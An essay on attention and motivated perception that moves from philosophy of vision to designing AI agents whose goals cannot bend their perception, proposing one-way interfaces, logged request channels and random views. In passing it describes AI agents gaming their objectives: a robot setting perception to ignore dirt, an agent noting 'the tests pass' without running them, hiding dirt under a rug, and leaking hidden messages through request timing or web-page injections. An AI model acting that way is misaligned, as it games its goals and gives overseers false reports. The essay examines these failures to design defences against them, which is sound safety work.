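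One of Firestone and Scholl's examples is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to face either of two ways. People seem able to switch between the two at will, but experiments traced the switches to which corner a person attended to, since attended surfaces tend to look closer. Firestone and Scholl admit that researchers have tested this explanation less thoroughly than their other explanations, and that attention sometimes affects vision in richer ways.

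The philosophers Christopher Mole and Wayne Wu deny that attention is a gate in front of vision. Mole draws on the biased-competition model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on attention. In this model, stimuli compete for influence over neurons at every level of perception, and a signal from elsewhere in the brain biases each competition without deciding it. If attention is this whole competition, it does not come before perception. Comparing attention to turning the head also fits some cases badly. A listener can attend to the pitch of a note and then to its timbre, although both reach the ear from the same place.

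In *Shaking up the mind's ground floor*, Wu accepts the comparison for eye movements but not for attention without them. He holds that cognition penetrates vision if vision uses information from cognition and this explains why it produced one output instead of another from the same input. Suppose a person sees two balls and intends to kick one. On Wu's account, the visual system uses information about the intended target to favour that ball's signals over the other's. A different intention would have produced a different output from the same image, so the condition is met.

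The disagreement comes partly from different standards for cognitive penetration. Pylyshyn requires the change in vision to make sense given the content of the belief or goal, while Wu requires only that vision compute with information from cognition. In *Attention and the Cognitive Penetrability of Perception*, Stokes grants that spatial attention explains away some supposed cases of penetration, but argues that cognition can also affect perception through attention.

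Neither standard settles whether attention distorts perception. An influence that doesn't count as penetration can still mislead a person if it changes how something looks and the person doesn't allow for it.

### The contrast experiment

Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested whether attention changes how strong a pattern looks. Sixteen observers kept their eyes on a central point while two striped patches appeared, one on each side, for 40 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to look at them directly. Just beforehand, a black dot flashed either at the centre or above where one of the patches would appear. A dot near a patch drew attention to it automatically, although observers knew the dot gave no information about either patch. Each patch tilted left or right, and observers reported the tilt of whichever one looked higher in contrast. Their answers showed which patch they had picked, while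 the instructions kept them focused on the tilt.

One patch always had 6% contrast. When the dot flashed at the centre, the other patch looked equal to it at 6%. When the dot flashed above the other patch, that patch needed only 3.5% contrast to look equal, at least with the finer of the two stripe patterns. A cued 6% patch looked like an uncued one of 8.5%. In a second experiment with higher-contrast patches, a cued 16% patch looked like an uncued one of 22%, and a cued 22% patch looked like one of 28%. The cue also made observers better at judging the tilt of the stripes, even though it exaggerated the contrast.

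Carrasco and colleagues ran two tests of whether observers simply favoured the side with the dot. In the first, they showed the dot half a second before the patches, by which time this kind of attention has faded, and the effect disappeared. In the second, they asked ten observers to pick the patch with the *lower* contrast. They chose the cued patch less often, whereas a habit of favouring the dot would have made them choose it more often.

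Schneider (2006) proposed that the dot and the patch interact in the visual system independently of attention. Ling and Carrasco (2007), in *Transient covert attention does alter appearance*, defended the original interpretation. The half-second control can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a sensory interaction might fade as quickly as attention does.

Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt replicated the effect but attributed it to guessing. They suggest that when patches are almost invisible, a dot makes people believe that something appeared beside it. They got the same results when the dot came after the patches, which counts against the claim that attention had changed how the patches looked. Asking for the lower-contrast patch wouldn't rule out such guesses, since someone who believes they saw only the cued patch will name the other one as fainter. Guessing can't easily explain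 an effect on patches of 22% contrast, which are easy to see. But Prinzmetal and colleagues found no effect at higher contrasts, so the two groups disagree about the data as well as the explanation.

The experiment also tested attention captured by a flash rather than directed by a goal. Firestone and Scholl cite separate evidence that voluntary attention makes transparent surfaces look darker. They accept that attention can change how things look, and treat many such changes as changes of input. But changing the input by turning one's head doesn't normally make a pattern with 6% contrast look like one with 8.5%.

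### A missing gain

Wu relies on a model of neural processing called *divisive normalisation*. In a simplified version, the response to stimulus $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{g_i\,x_i}{c + \sum_j g_j\,x_j},$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of the stimulus, $g_i$ is the gain that attention gives it, and $c$ is a constant. Attending to one stimulus raises its own response and, through the denominator, lowers the others. The table takes $c = 5$ and gives invented strengths to two patches.

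| Situation | Strengths (left, right) | Gains (left, right) | Responses (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal patches, no attention | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Equal patches, attention to the left | 10, 10 | 3, 1 | 0.67, 0.22 |
| Stronger left patch, no attention | 30, 10 | 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.22 |

A later stage that receives only the responses can't distinguish the last two situations. If it also receives the gains, it can divide each response by its gain and get 0.22 for both patches in the second situation, which shows that they are equal. Allowing for a test's leniency when interpreting its result is the same kind of correction. The correction works badly when attention has reduced a signal almost to zero, because dividing by a gain of 0.1 makes any noise added after the gain is applied ten times larger. It fails if the gain is zero.

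Changing how signals are weighted isn't always a distortion. Some theorists hold that attention weights each signal by how precise the brain expects it to be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of relying more on hearing when fog descends. Suppose a driver judges a car to be 20 metres away by sight and 30 by hearing. In clear weather, the typical errors are 1 metre for sight and 3 for hearing. Weighting each judgement by the inverse of its squared error gives sight 90% of the weight and an estimate of 21 metres. If fog raises the error of sight to 3 metres, the weights should be equal and the estimate 25 metres.

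A driver who wanted the car to be further away could also estimate the distance at 25 metres in clear weather by giving sight too little weight. As Firestone and Scholl argue, the weights have the same effect whatever the reason for them. But the reason does determine whether the weights are right. They are right if they are based on the reliability of the signals, and they distort the estimate if they are based on the driver's wishes.

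The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection by Ransom and colleagues that weighting by precision can't account for some voluntary attention. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that voluntary attention could stem from beliefs instead of desires. If so, desires wouldn't set the weights directly, but they could still influence them through wishful beliefs.

### When an experience stops supporting a belief

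In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012), the philosopher Susanna Siegel asks how such influences affect a person's reasons for belief. In her example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel compares this to gossip that returns to the person who started it, since Jill's seemingly new evidence comes from her own earlier belief.

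Siegel develops the idea in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), arguing that an experience can itself be more or less rational, depending on how it arose. An experience shaped by a wish or an unfounded belief gives less support to a belief based on it, even if the person is unaware of the influence. Good background knowledge need not weaken this support. For example, a radiologist's training may help them see a tumour that a novice would miss.

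Siegel extends the worry to selection. An interviewer's prejudice might make them notice every slip by candidates from one group and few by anyone else. Each slip they notice really happened, so their experience is good evidence that the candidate slipped, but it is poor evidence that the group makes more mistakes, because the interviewer would notice more of the group's mistakes even if it made no more than others.

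A common objection is that Jill can't tell her experience from an ordinary one, and it would be odd for her to doubt that someone who plainly looks angry is angry. Hughes, in *Epistemic Feedback Loops*, answers by separating how people acquire evidence from how they respond to it. Jill responds normally, but her way of acquiring evidence could easily mislead her. Hughes means the account to cover simple agents too, such as a dog that sees a stick as a sausage because it hopes for a sausage. He also holds that if a person knew their own suspicion had produced the angry look, the look would no longer be evidence of anger.

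That is right if Jill's suspicion would make any face look angry to her. If the suspicion affects her less, an angry look is still some evidence of anger, just as a yes to a leading question is still some evidence that the door was locked. But Jill could give that evidence the right weight only if she knew about the suspicion and how strongly it affects her.

### Crops and weighted sums in machines

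*Hard attention* in a machine means picking one region and processing only that. Vision-language models that zoom do this when they crop a photograph. The crop's coordinates can stay in the model's context, so the model can later check which part it enlarged and treat the rest as unexamined instead of empty.

Neural networks more often use *soft attention*, a learned weighting of internal signals:

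$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is the signal from region $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The network calculates new weights for each input. In a language model, the input includes the user's instructions, so the task can affect the weights. The next stage receives $z$ without a separate list of the weights.

Suppose a network scores two parts of a floor for dirt and gets 0 and 10. Averaging the scores with equal weights gives 5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1, the same result as two almost clean areas that each score 1. Even knowing the weights isn't enough to recover the scores, because one sum can't determine two unknown numbers. In the neural model above, the two responses stayed separate, so knowing the gains was enough to compare the patches.

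Transformers, the networks behind most language models, lose less information than this example suggests. They calculate many weighted sums in parallel, and each layer normally adds its result to the existing signal instead of replacing it, so information that one sum suppresses can survive elsewhere. Training can also adjust later layers to compensate for the weights that usually occur. If a new goal changes the weights in a way that never occurred in training, those layers may be unable to correct for the change.

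### LeCun's configurator

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposes a design that adjusts perception to the task. The design has a perception module, a world model, a cost module that scores states of the world, a short-term memory and an actor that proposes actions. A sixth module, the *configurator*, adjusts the others for the current task. It can change their parameters and attention, and it primes perception to extract the information the task requires. LeCun suggests that if the modules are transformers, the configurator could adjust them by feeding them extra inputs. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals.

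The motive is sensible, since most details of a scene are irrelevant to any one task, and adapting a single world model to each task avoids building many. But besides choosing where to look, the configurator can make perception produce a different estimate from the same camera image when the task changes.

Suppose the configurator sets a factory robot to read barcodes and ignore surface marks. If a later stage uses the estimate to check a part for scratches, it may find none listed, and it needs a way to tell whether perception checked for scratches and detected none or didn't check at all. The configurator is connected to every module, so a designer could have it send its settings to the later stages too, but those stages would also have to learn how each setting changes perception's errors. The estimate should list properties that perception didn't extract as "unknown" instead of "none",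 and the robot would have to process the image again to measure them.

The cost module needs the same information. LeCun fixes part of it so that learning can't change the system's basic drives, but this doesn't protect the estimates the module scores. If a cleaning robot's cost rises with its estimate of the dirt in a room, a configurator that learns to reduce the cost could set perception to ignore dirt. The camera would still record the dirt and the cost function would be unchanged, but the robot would score a dirty room as clean.

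## One-way interfaces that still let the planner choose observations

LeCun's configurator directs attention, which any planner needs to do, but it also changes how perception interprets an image, which lets the robot's goals affect its beliefs. With a *one-way interface*, the planner can read perception's output but can't change its parameters, estimates or records. The planner can influence perception only by requesting observations through a limited path called the *request channel*.

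### Training signals, writes and requests

A planner can influence perception through training signals that change perception's parameters, writes that change an estimate or a record, and requests that change the observation perception receives.

| Flow | In a cleaning robot | What a one-way interface does |
|---|---|---|
| Training signals | Perception learns to overlook dirt because low estimates of dirt earned more reward | Blocks the flow by training perception only on prediction error |
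| Writes | The planner marks an unchecked room as clean | Blocks the flow by giving the planner read access only |
| Requests | The planner points the camera at a clean corner | Allows the flow but limits and logs it |

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, illustrates the danger of training signals with a story about a man named Ned. A deity redesigns Ned's brain so that when something bad happens, every synapse changes in whatever way makes that event less likely to happen again. Ned goes camping, hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The new rule makes camping less appealing to him, as the deity intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

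Training Ned's vision separately would stop it from misclassifying the spider. But his planner could still learn to keep his eyes shut, because that is a choice about what to observe.

The essay credits Abram Demski with the general remedy of dividing an agent into an "instrumental" part that learns to maximise reward and an "epistemic" part that never does. Byrnes thinks brains work somewhat like this. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn by prediction alone, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem not to learn at all.

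Writes are harder to block in a language model agent, because its context holds its own notes alongside its observations. If the agent writes "the tests pass" without running them, it may later treat that note as evidence. A designer can reduce this risk by storing each tool's output where the agent can't edit it and labelling notes as the agent's own.

### One cycle

Suppose a robot has to keep a room clean, and its designer divides the floor into 16 spots. The planner's menu has one request for each spot. A cycle then runs as follows:

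1. The planner reads the current estimates and picks one of the 16 requests.
2. A sensor controller, which the planner can't reprogram, carries out the request three times in four. Otherwise it draws a spot at random. It logs the request, the spot it viewed and whether it drew that spot at random.
3. Perception predicts what the camera will show at that spot and then turns the actual image into an estimate. Training changes its parameters only to reduce its prediction error.
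4. The belief update combines the estimate with the prior, using the likelihood for a view of that particular spot. Spots that nobody has viewed stay marked as unknown.

The likelihood has to take into account which spot was viewed. Suppose again that an unchecked room is equally likely to be entirely clean or half dirty. Seeing one clean corner raises the credence in "entirely clean" to two thirds. Eleven more views of the same corner should leave it there, assuming the corner stays clean. An update that treated all twelve as views of random spots would raise the credence above 99.9%.

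The update also has to account for why the planner chose the spot, and the log makes this easier. If the log contains all the planner's information about the room, the planner's choice provides no further evidence about the room. The update then doesn't need to model the planner's goals, even if they completely determine its choice.

This fails if the planner has another source of information. Suppose someone tells the planner they spilt juice by the sink, and it asks for a view of the sink. An update that doesn't include the message might count the juice as evidence that the rest of the floor is dirty too. The simplest fix is to log the message as an observation, so perception and the planner both receive it.

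The random views cover spots that the planner might never request. If half the spots are dirty and the planner always requests a clean one, each step still has a one in eight chance of revealing dirt. The chance of seeing no dirt is 12% after 16 steps and 1.4% after 32. Every spot also has at least a 1 in 64 chance of being viewed at each step, so reweighting can correct for the planner's selection. The random views matter for training too, because perception can't learn from its mistakes about places the camera never shows.

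The interface restricts what the planner can ask for, but the robot still acts on the world. It could push dirt under a rug, or park so close to a wall that all 16 requests return a picture of the wall. A camera that the robot can't move or block would prevent the second problem, but the robot could still hide dirt under the rug.

A module that the planner can't overrule also has a drawback. Byrnes describes knowing that a narrow footbridge is safe and still turning back, because his brainstem reacts as if it weren't. A robot's planner may likewise have good reason to think that its camera is miscalibrated but be unable to correct the estimates. The menu could therefore include a request to view a reference card of known colour, so that the planner could supply evidence of the fault without being able to dictate the correction.

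### What a limit of four bits prevents

Choosing one of 16 requests conveys at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits per step. If the controller replaces a quarter of the requests at random, the views themselves convey at most 3 bits per step on average. A 500-character request in free text can hold 4,000 bits at 8 bits per character, as many as 1,000 choices from the menu.

The difference matters when perception is a language model. A planner could write "check the corner, and treat dark patches as shadows", which requests an observation but also tells perception how to interpret it. The planner can't fit that instruction into a single choice between numbered spots. It could encode the instruction in a long series of choices, but perception would respond to it only if it had learned the code.

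If the planner decides when to send a request, the timing can carry information too. The NRL Pump, which the US Naval Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s, addresses an older version of this problem in computer security. It passes messages from a less secret computer system to a more secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements, but a malicious program on the secret side could leak secrets by delaying those acknowledgements in a pattern. The Pump therefore stores each message and sends its own acknowledgement after a random delay based on the secret side's average response time. The secret side still influences that average, so the Pump slows leaks but doesn't stop them completely. For the robot, it's simpler to take exactly one request from the planner at each tick of a clock.

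The comparison is limited because an acknowledgement should carry almost no information, whereas a request has to convey a real choice. An inspector with a bonus for passing parts needs only one bit to choose the lenient test over the strict one. Shrinking the menu could even make one-sided choices worse by removing the more revealing tests. The limit on bits therefore helps against hidden messages, while the log and the random views help against one-sided choices.

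One-way interfaces do not protect the planner from what it reads. A web page can contain an instruction to abandon the task, and perception may pass that text on accurately. A designer has to separately limit how such text can affect a plan.

### Designs that learn a model of the world

Several reinforcement learning systems already contain a learned model and a planner or policy that uses it. They differ in how much the goal shapes the model.

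Dreamer comes closest to a one-way interface. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a sequence model predicts the next code from the earlier ones and the actions taken. A separate network, the actor, chooses actions. The encoder and the rest of the world model learn by minimising the expected value of

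$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the sequence model to predict the codes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder to make them more predictable. The reward influences what the codes contain, but the loss falls when the predicted reward matches the actual one, however low, so overly optimistic predictions don't reduce the loss.

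The encoder also has an incentive to leave almost everything out of its codes, because such codes are very easy to predict, much like a dark room. Reconstructing the observation discourages this, and training also ignores $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ whenever they fall below about 1.44 bits.

The actor learns from sequences that the world model generates. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the previous version, explains that the world model stays fixed during this step, so the actor's training signals don't affect the world model's codes.

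Requests, however, are almost unrestricted. The actor's actions determine what data the world model learns from. The actor gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably, but no part of its experience follows an outside schedule. The model receives each action as an input, so it can account for changes in the view caused by the agent turning. But its predictions may stay badly wrong for places the actor has no reason to visit.

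Dreamer is also evidence that an agent can still be competent when the actor's training signals are blocked. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. These results come from games and simulations, where a bad belief usually soon lowers the score.

In MuZero, the goal shapes the model. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played board games using the actual rules, so a game engine could calculate each next position exactly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. MuZero has to learn its own model. It converts observations into a hidden state, predicts the next hidden state and reward after an action, and predicts which actions are promising (the policy) and how much reward will follow (the value). According to *On the role of planning in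 model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), it never learns to predict observations. Its model learns only from predicting rewards, values and policies, and the planner's search supplies the policy targets. The planner's output therefore helps train the perception that the planner relies on.

This does not directly push MuZero toward overly optimistic predictions, since its reward predictions still have to match the rewards it receives. The goal mainly affects what the model leaves out. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, says that hidden states are free to represent whatever helps predict values and policies. If scratches on a part never affected the reward, a factory robot trained this way might not represent them. A new manager who cared about scratches would then get no information about them from the robot, even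 though it had looked at thousands of parts.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, go further and train the model and the policy on the same objective. The model earns credit both for realistic predictions and for predictions that lead to high reward. They prove that the model that does best on this objective is optimistic. If a sequence of events $\tau$ has true probability $p(\tau)$ and brings a total reward $R(\tau)$, the ideal model gives it the probability

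$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}.$$

Suppose a plan succeeds one time in five, and that success earns 10 and failure 1. The model then predicts success with probability $2/2.8$, or 71%.

The experiments show the same optimism. In a grid world where random drift pushed the agent in every direction equally, the learned model predicted drift towards the goal. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. The optimism seems to have helped exploration, since the method learned faster in the grid world than a standard algorithm that had the correct model.

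Eysenbach and colleagues prevent the optimism from misleading the policy by penalising the policy for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. If the penalty is estimated perfectly, their objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected reward, so a policy that scores well on it must also do well in reality. But the penalty discouraged exploration in the robot control tasks, so they removed it from the policy's reward there and lost the guarantee.

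| Design | What trains the model | What determines the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Errors in predicting observations, rewards and its own codes | The actor |
| MuZero | Errors in predicting rewards, values and policies | The planner's search |
| *Mismatched No More* | Realism and high reward together | Mostly the policy |
| The cleaning robot above | Errors in predicting observations | The planner for three quarters, chance for the rest |

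Training a model only on prediction has its own weakness, because a policy may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. This problem motivated Eysenbach and colleagues' work. In a drawer-opening task, a rival method with a prediction-trained model greatly overestimated the value of its actions, probably for this reason, while their method's estimates were more accurate.

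The planner can be misled in this way without altering the model. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 1.5. Before carrying out that plan, a planner with a request channel can request observations of whatever the plan depends on.

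Language model agents may be further from the one-way design than Dreamer is. The same network usually reads the observations and picks the actions. If developers train all of it on task reward, the reward can also change how it interprets observations, as it can in Ned's brain.

### Byrnes's loophole

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes (2023) describes the human brain in terms that would also fit Dreamer. A world model learns by predicting sensory input, and a separate system learns to choose actions that bring reward. This explains why people don't spend all day opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash. Looking inside once corrects the belief, even if the person hoped to see something else.

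Byrnes then points out a loophole. People's decisions determine where they are, what they read and whom they talk to, and therefore what data their world model learns from. Suppose someone wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about how one-sided the search was. Their world model will learn the belief from the stories.

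The kind of reasoner Salow describes would give the stories little weight, because such a search would probably turn up 50 of them whether or not socialists were unusually violent. Byrnes's method works because the world model learns from the stories as they come and the person keeps the search itself out of mind. The request log wouldn't make anyone run the opposite search, but it would stop the search from being left out, since the update would receive the search terms along with the stories. The update could then discount the stories if its likelihood covered such searches.

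Byrnes describes a second route from desires to beliefs that doesn't depend on choosing observations. *Valence* is his term for the brain's running assessment of how good or bad a thought is, and he thinks the world model receives it as sense data, like a smell. Valence then affects which things the brain groups together. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. Byrnes thinks this can be useful, because concepts that track good and bad help people make decisions.

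In an artificial agent, feeding valence to perception would make the planner's evaluations part of the data behind its estimates, which the one-way interface is meant to prevent. Gunnar Zarncke, commenting on the post, doubts that the brain needs this input and warns that using a control signal as an input can have unexpected results. A designer can leave valence out of perception because the planner can evaluate an estimate after reading it.

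### Whether closing the loophole cripples the agent

Byrnes doubts that anyone could build an advanced AI whose desires had no effect on its beliefs, except by "crippling its competence" or making it learn more slowly. He supports this with a dilemma that he considers "pretty watertight":

- If an AI can apply its full intelligence and motivation to improving its own thinking and choosing what to learn from, it will be at least somewhat susceptible to motivated reasoning.
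- If it can't, it will probably never do innovative science at a human level. His examples are GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through programs of limited length and running time.

The two cases cover every possible AI only because the second is so broad. It includes both a system that chooses none of its data and a robot whose planner chooses three quarters of its observations. GPT-4 and AIXItl are poor guides to how such a robot would behave. The dilemma works only if even a mild restriction would be ruinous, and Byrnes doesn't argue for that.

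His claim about unrestricted agents is more convincing, though it combines two kinds of failure, ignorance and false belief. An agent that chooses its own observations can always avoid learning something it would rather not know. This need not lead it to believe something false, as long as its update takes its requests into account. Real learning systems often don't do this properly, so "at least some" susceptibility is a safe prediction. But the interface can reduce false beliefs even if the agent can still avoid unwelcome information.

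Carl Shulman suggested in the comments that developers could build an AI whose only drives, apart from short-run prediction of data, are to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. Its desires would still affect its beliefs, but mostly by making them more accurate. Byrnes thought this was a good motivation to include but wouldn't want it to be the only one, at least in the kind of AI he expects. That seems right for an agent that also has to clean rooms or design solar panels, since its other goals would again give it reasons to look selectively.

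Shulman also proposed requiring an AI's reasoning to score well on classifiers trained to recognise good habits of thought, to make it harder for the AI to believe or defend false claims. Byrnes replied that reinforcement learning on forecasting would produce much the same result, because the part of the AI that evaluates its thoughts would learn to rate such habits highly. The two approaches differ more when the AI has goals besides forecasting, because separately trained classifiers wouldn't learn to give higher scores to thoughts that serve those goals. The AI might still learn to satisfy the classifiers without reasoning well.

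Charlie Steiner questioned whether the bias is fundamental. Byrnes restated the objection using the example of an AI that has designed a widget. The thought "the widget will fail" should count against a plan to build the widget, but it is exactly what the AI should consider when looking for flaws. People evaluate thoughts in much the same way in both cases, which is one reason they flinch from bad news. An AI might be able to switch between two ways of evaluating thoughts.

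Byrnes tentatively replied that this probably wouldn't work. An agent may need to plan and look for flaws at the same time, and it has to divide its time between them, so it needs a common scale for comparing their value. He expected learned habits of thought to handle this better than a rule written by programmers.

The value of information is such a currency, at least in principle. An agent that scores its tests this way has a reason to run the factory's strict test even though a fault is bad news, because finding the fault lets it scrap the part. The agent would flinch from the test if it instead scored tests by how pleasant it expected the results to be. Byrnes could fairly answer that agents can rarely calculate the value of information exactly, and that a learned approximation might confuse the two scores.

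His claim about restricted agents was easier to accept in 2023, when GPT-4 mostly answered from what it had learned in training. Many newer language models search for documents, zoom in on images and run tests. They gained these abilities by moving towards the unrestricted case, so they don't refute his claim. Developers keep providing these abilities, which suggests that choosing observations is useful.

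Some partial restrictions hinder a planner much more than others. If the controller overrides a quarter of the requests, the planner needs about 16 steps to make 12 observations of its own choosing, a third more than it would otherwise need. This delay is significant but manageable, and some of the random views will also be useful. A fixed menu of 16 requests is much worse for a scientist, who often needs a measurement that nobody thought to list. A designer could let a research agent write its requests as programs, but this would give up most of the protection against hidden messages. The designer could still keep the log, the random observations and the separately trained perception module.

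Byrnes doesn't think the loophole matters very much in the long run. He expects a sufficiently smart AI to see that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that counteract its biases, as some people do. But in his reply to Shulman, he points out that people can invent things and found companies while being confidently wrong about religion or politics, where mistakes have few immediate consequences for them. An AI could be just as capable and still neglect any question where being wrong has no consequences for it. Byrnes worries that a well-meaning AI with such biases might do something catastrophic by accident.

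## What makes not looking a deliberate avoidance

*Deliberate avoidance* means not making an available observation because of what it might show. An inspector who ships a part untested is doing this if they suspect a fault and prefer not to find it, but not if they are just saving time or don't know that a test exists.

### The conditions

An agent deliberately avoids an observation if it meets three conditions:

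1. It knows that it could make the observation.
2. It thinks that the result may be unwelcome, meaning that receiving the result would set back its current goals or simply feel bad.
3. It would have looked, at the same cost, if it had expected a welcome result.

The third condition separates avoidance from other reasons for not testing, because each reason would respond to a different change.

| Why the inspector has no test result to act on | What would change that |
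|---|---|
| The test takes too long | A quicker test |
| The inspector doesn't know about the test | A colleague who mentions it |
| No result would alter the decision | A decision that depends on the result |
| The inspector ran the test but misread the result | A more careful reading |
| The inspector fears a fail | A reason to expect a pass |

The misread test resembles the case in which DeepEyes zoomed in on a television remote and still identified it as a smartphone. DeepEyes had made the observation, so the error happened afterwards.

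People can also have mixed motives for not looking. Suppose an inspector will spend up to ten minutes testing a promising part but only five on a suspicious one. If the test takes eight minutes, the inspector skips the suspicious part partly because of the time, but this still counts as avoidance because the inspector would have spent eight minutes on a promising part. If the test takes twelve minutes, the inspector skips both parts, and the time is enough to explain why.

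The comparison must also hold the test's usefulness fixed. Under the factory's original payoffs, the strict test is worth 6.2 for a part with a 20% chance of a fault. It is worth nothing for a part with a 99% chance, because the inspector should scrap that part even if it passes. An inspector who tests the first part but not the second may just be using the rig sensibly.

An agent can meet all three conditions without ever thinking "I had better not look", as long as its choice to look depends on how welcome it expects the result to be.

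### Willful blindness in law

Courts face a similar problem, because many laws apply only to people who act knowingly, which gives people a reason not to know. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that *willful blindness* requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

The full opinion, available from the World Intellectual Property Organization, concerns a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features for an American customer. The fryer had no US patent markings because Pentalpha bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha's chief executive, a named inventor on many US patents, knew that products for foreign markets usually lack them. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents that its fryer might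 infringe, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He failed to find SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

Pentalpha commissioned a check but withheld the fact that would have most helped it succeed. The lawyer's letter was therefore like a pass on the lenient test. The Court could imagine no motive for withholding the fact except to be able to deny knowledge later.

The legal test is narrower than the definition of deliberate avoidance. A lower court had ruled against Pentalpha for deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected that standard, because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to stay ignorant. Someone who merely knows of a substantial, unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of it but didn't is negligent.

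An inspector who fears a part will fail and leaves the test rig switched off avoids an observation, but probably isn't willfully blind. Doing nothing is not an active step, and a 20% chance that a part is faulty is not a high probability. Whether the probability is high depends on how the fact is described, though. If the inspector ships ten untested parts, the chance that at least one is faulty is 89%.

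The law has a reason to be strict, since it treats willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Supreme Court had let willful blindness replace actual knowledge. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that even this went too far because a person can think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none, and because blame may depend on someone's reasons for staying ignorant. His example was a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying. The definition of deliberate avoidance does not settle whether someone is to blame. It identifies a motive that can affect what an agent learns whether the risk is 20% or 90%.

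### When a free test has negative value

Suppose that the factory changes its rules so that shipping any part earns the inspector 10, and the charge of 50 applies only if the inspector ships a part after a failed test. Shipping an untested part now earns 10 for certain. With the strict test, 74% of parts pass and earn 10 each. Shipping a failed part would bring in $10-50=-40$, so the inspector scraps the other 26% and earns nothing on them. The value of the test is

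$$0.74 \times 10 - 10 = -2.6.$$

The lenient test passes 92.4% of parts, so it is worth −0.76. If the factory requires a test but doesn't specify which, the inspector will choose the lenient one.

Good proved that a free observation can't have negative expected value for an ideal reasoner. This inspector pays nothing for the test, updates correctly and makes the best decision afterwards. But the proof also assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on whether the inspector has looked. Here it does, because shipping the same faulty part earns 10 if nobody has tested it but loses 40 if it has failed a test.

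The test is still as informative as before. Suppose each faulty part costs the customer 60. Without testing, the inspector earns 10 per part and the customer loses 12 on average, a combined loss of 2. With the strict test, the inspector earns 7.4 and the customer loses 1.2, a combined gain of 6.2. The test is worth 8.2 to them together, although the inspector earns more without it.

### Choosing not to know who gets hurt

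In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang ran an experiment in which many people chose not to learn information that was free. One player chose between option A, which paid the chooser $6 and another player $1, and option B, which paid both players $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 74% took the fair option, B.

In a second version, a coin toss determined whether the other player's payments were swapped. If they were, A was better for both players. Choosers knew their own payments and could click a button to reveal the other player's. About half didn't click. When the payments weren't swapped, only 37% chose B.

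Clicking takes a little effort and delays the reward, so some people may have been avoiding the click rather than the information. In Larson and Capra's (2009) *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, looking and not looking took the same time and effort. Choosers opened one of two folders, one showing the other player's payments and the other hiding them. They then took their pay from envelopes in private, so even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Of the choosers who could stay ignorant, 53% opened the folder that hid the payments. When the players' interests conflicted, 78% of choices were fair with full information, compared with 22% when choosers could avoid it. The experiment had only 54 participants, half of them choosers, so the percentages are rough, but effort and delay can't easily explain the result.

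Indifference could explain some of it, because someone who doesn't care about the other player has no use for the information. Suppose that a chooser values each dollar for the other player at $w$ dollars of their own. With full information, they choose B if

$$5+5w > 6+w, \quad\text{that is, if } w > 0.25.$$

If they don't look, A is worth $6+3w$ on average, and B is always worth a dollar less. If they look and then pick whichever option pays the other player $5, they get $5.5+5w$, which is more than $6+3w$ under the same condition, $w>0.25$. So anyone who would choose B out of concern for the other player's earnings should want to look.

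In the original experiment, only 26% of choosers were selfish with full information, but about half of those who could look didn't. If the two groups were alike, roughly a quarter of choosers would have been fair if they had known, yet chose not to know. For these people, knowing seems to have been a burden in itself, bringing, for example, guilt or a feeling of obligation. Good's premise fails here as it does in the factory, except that the burden is psychological.

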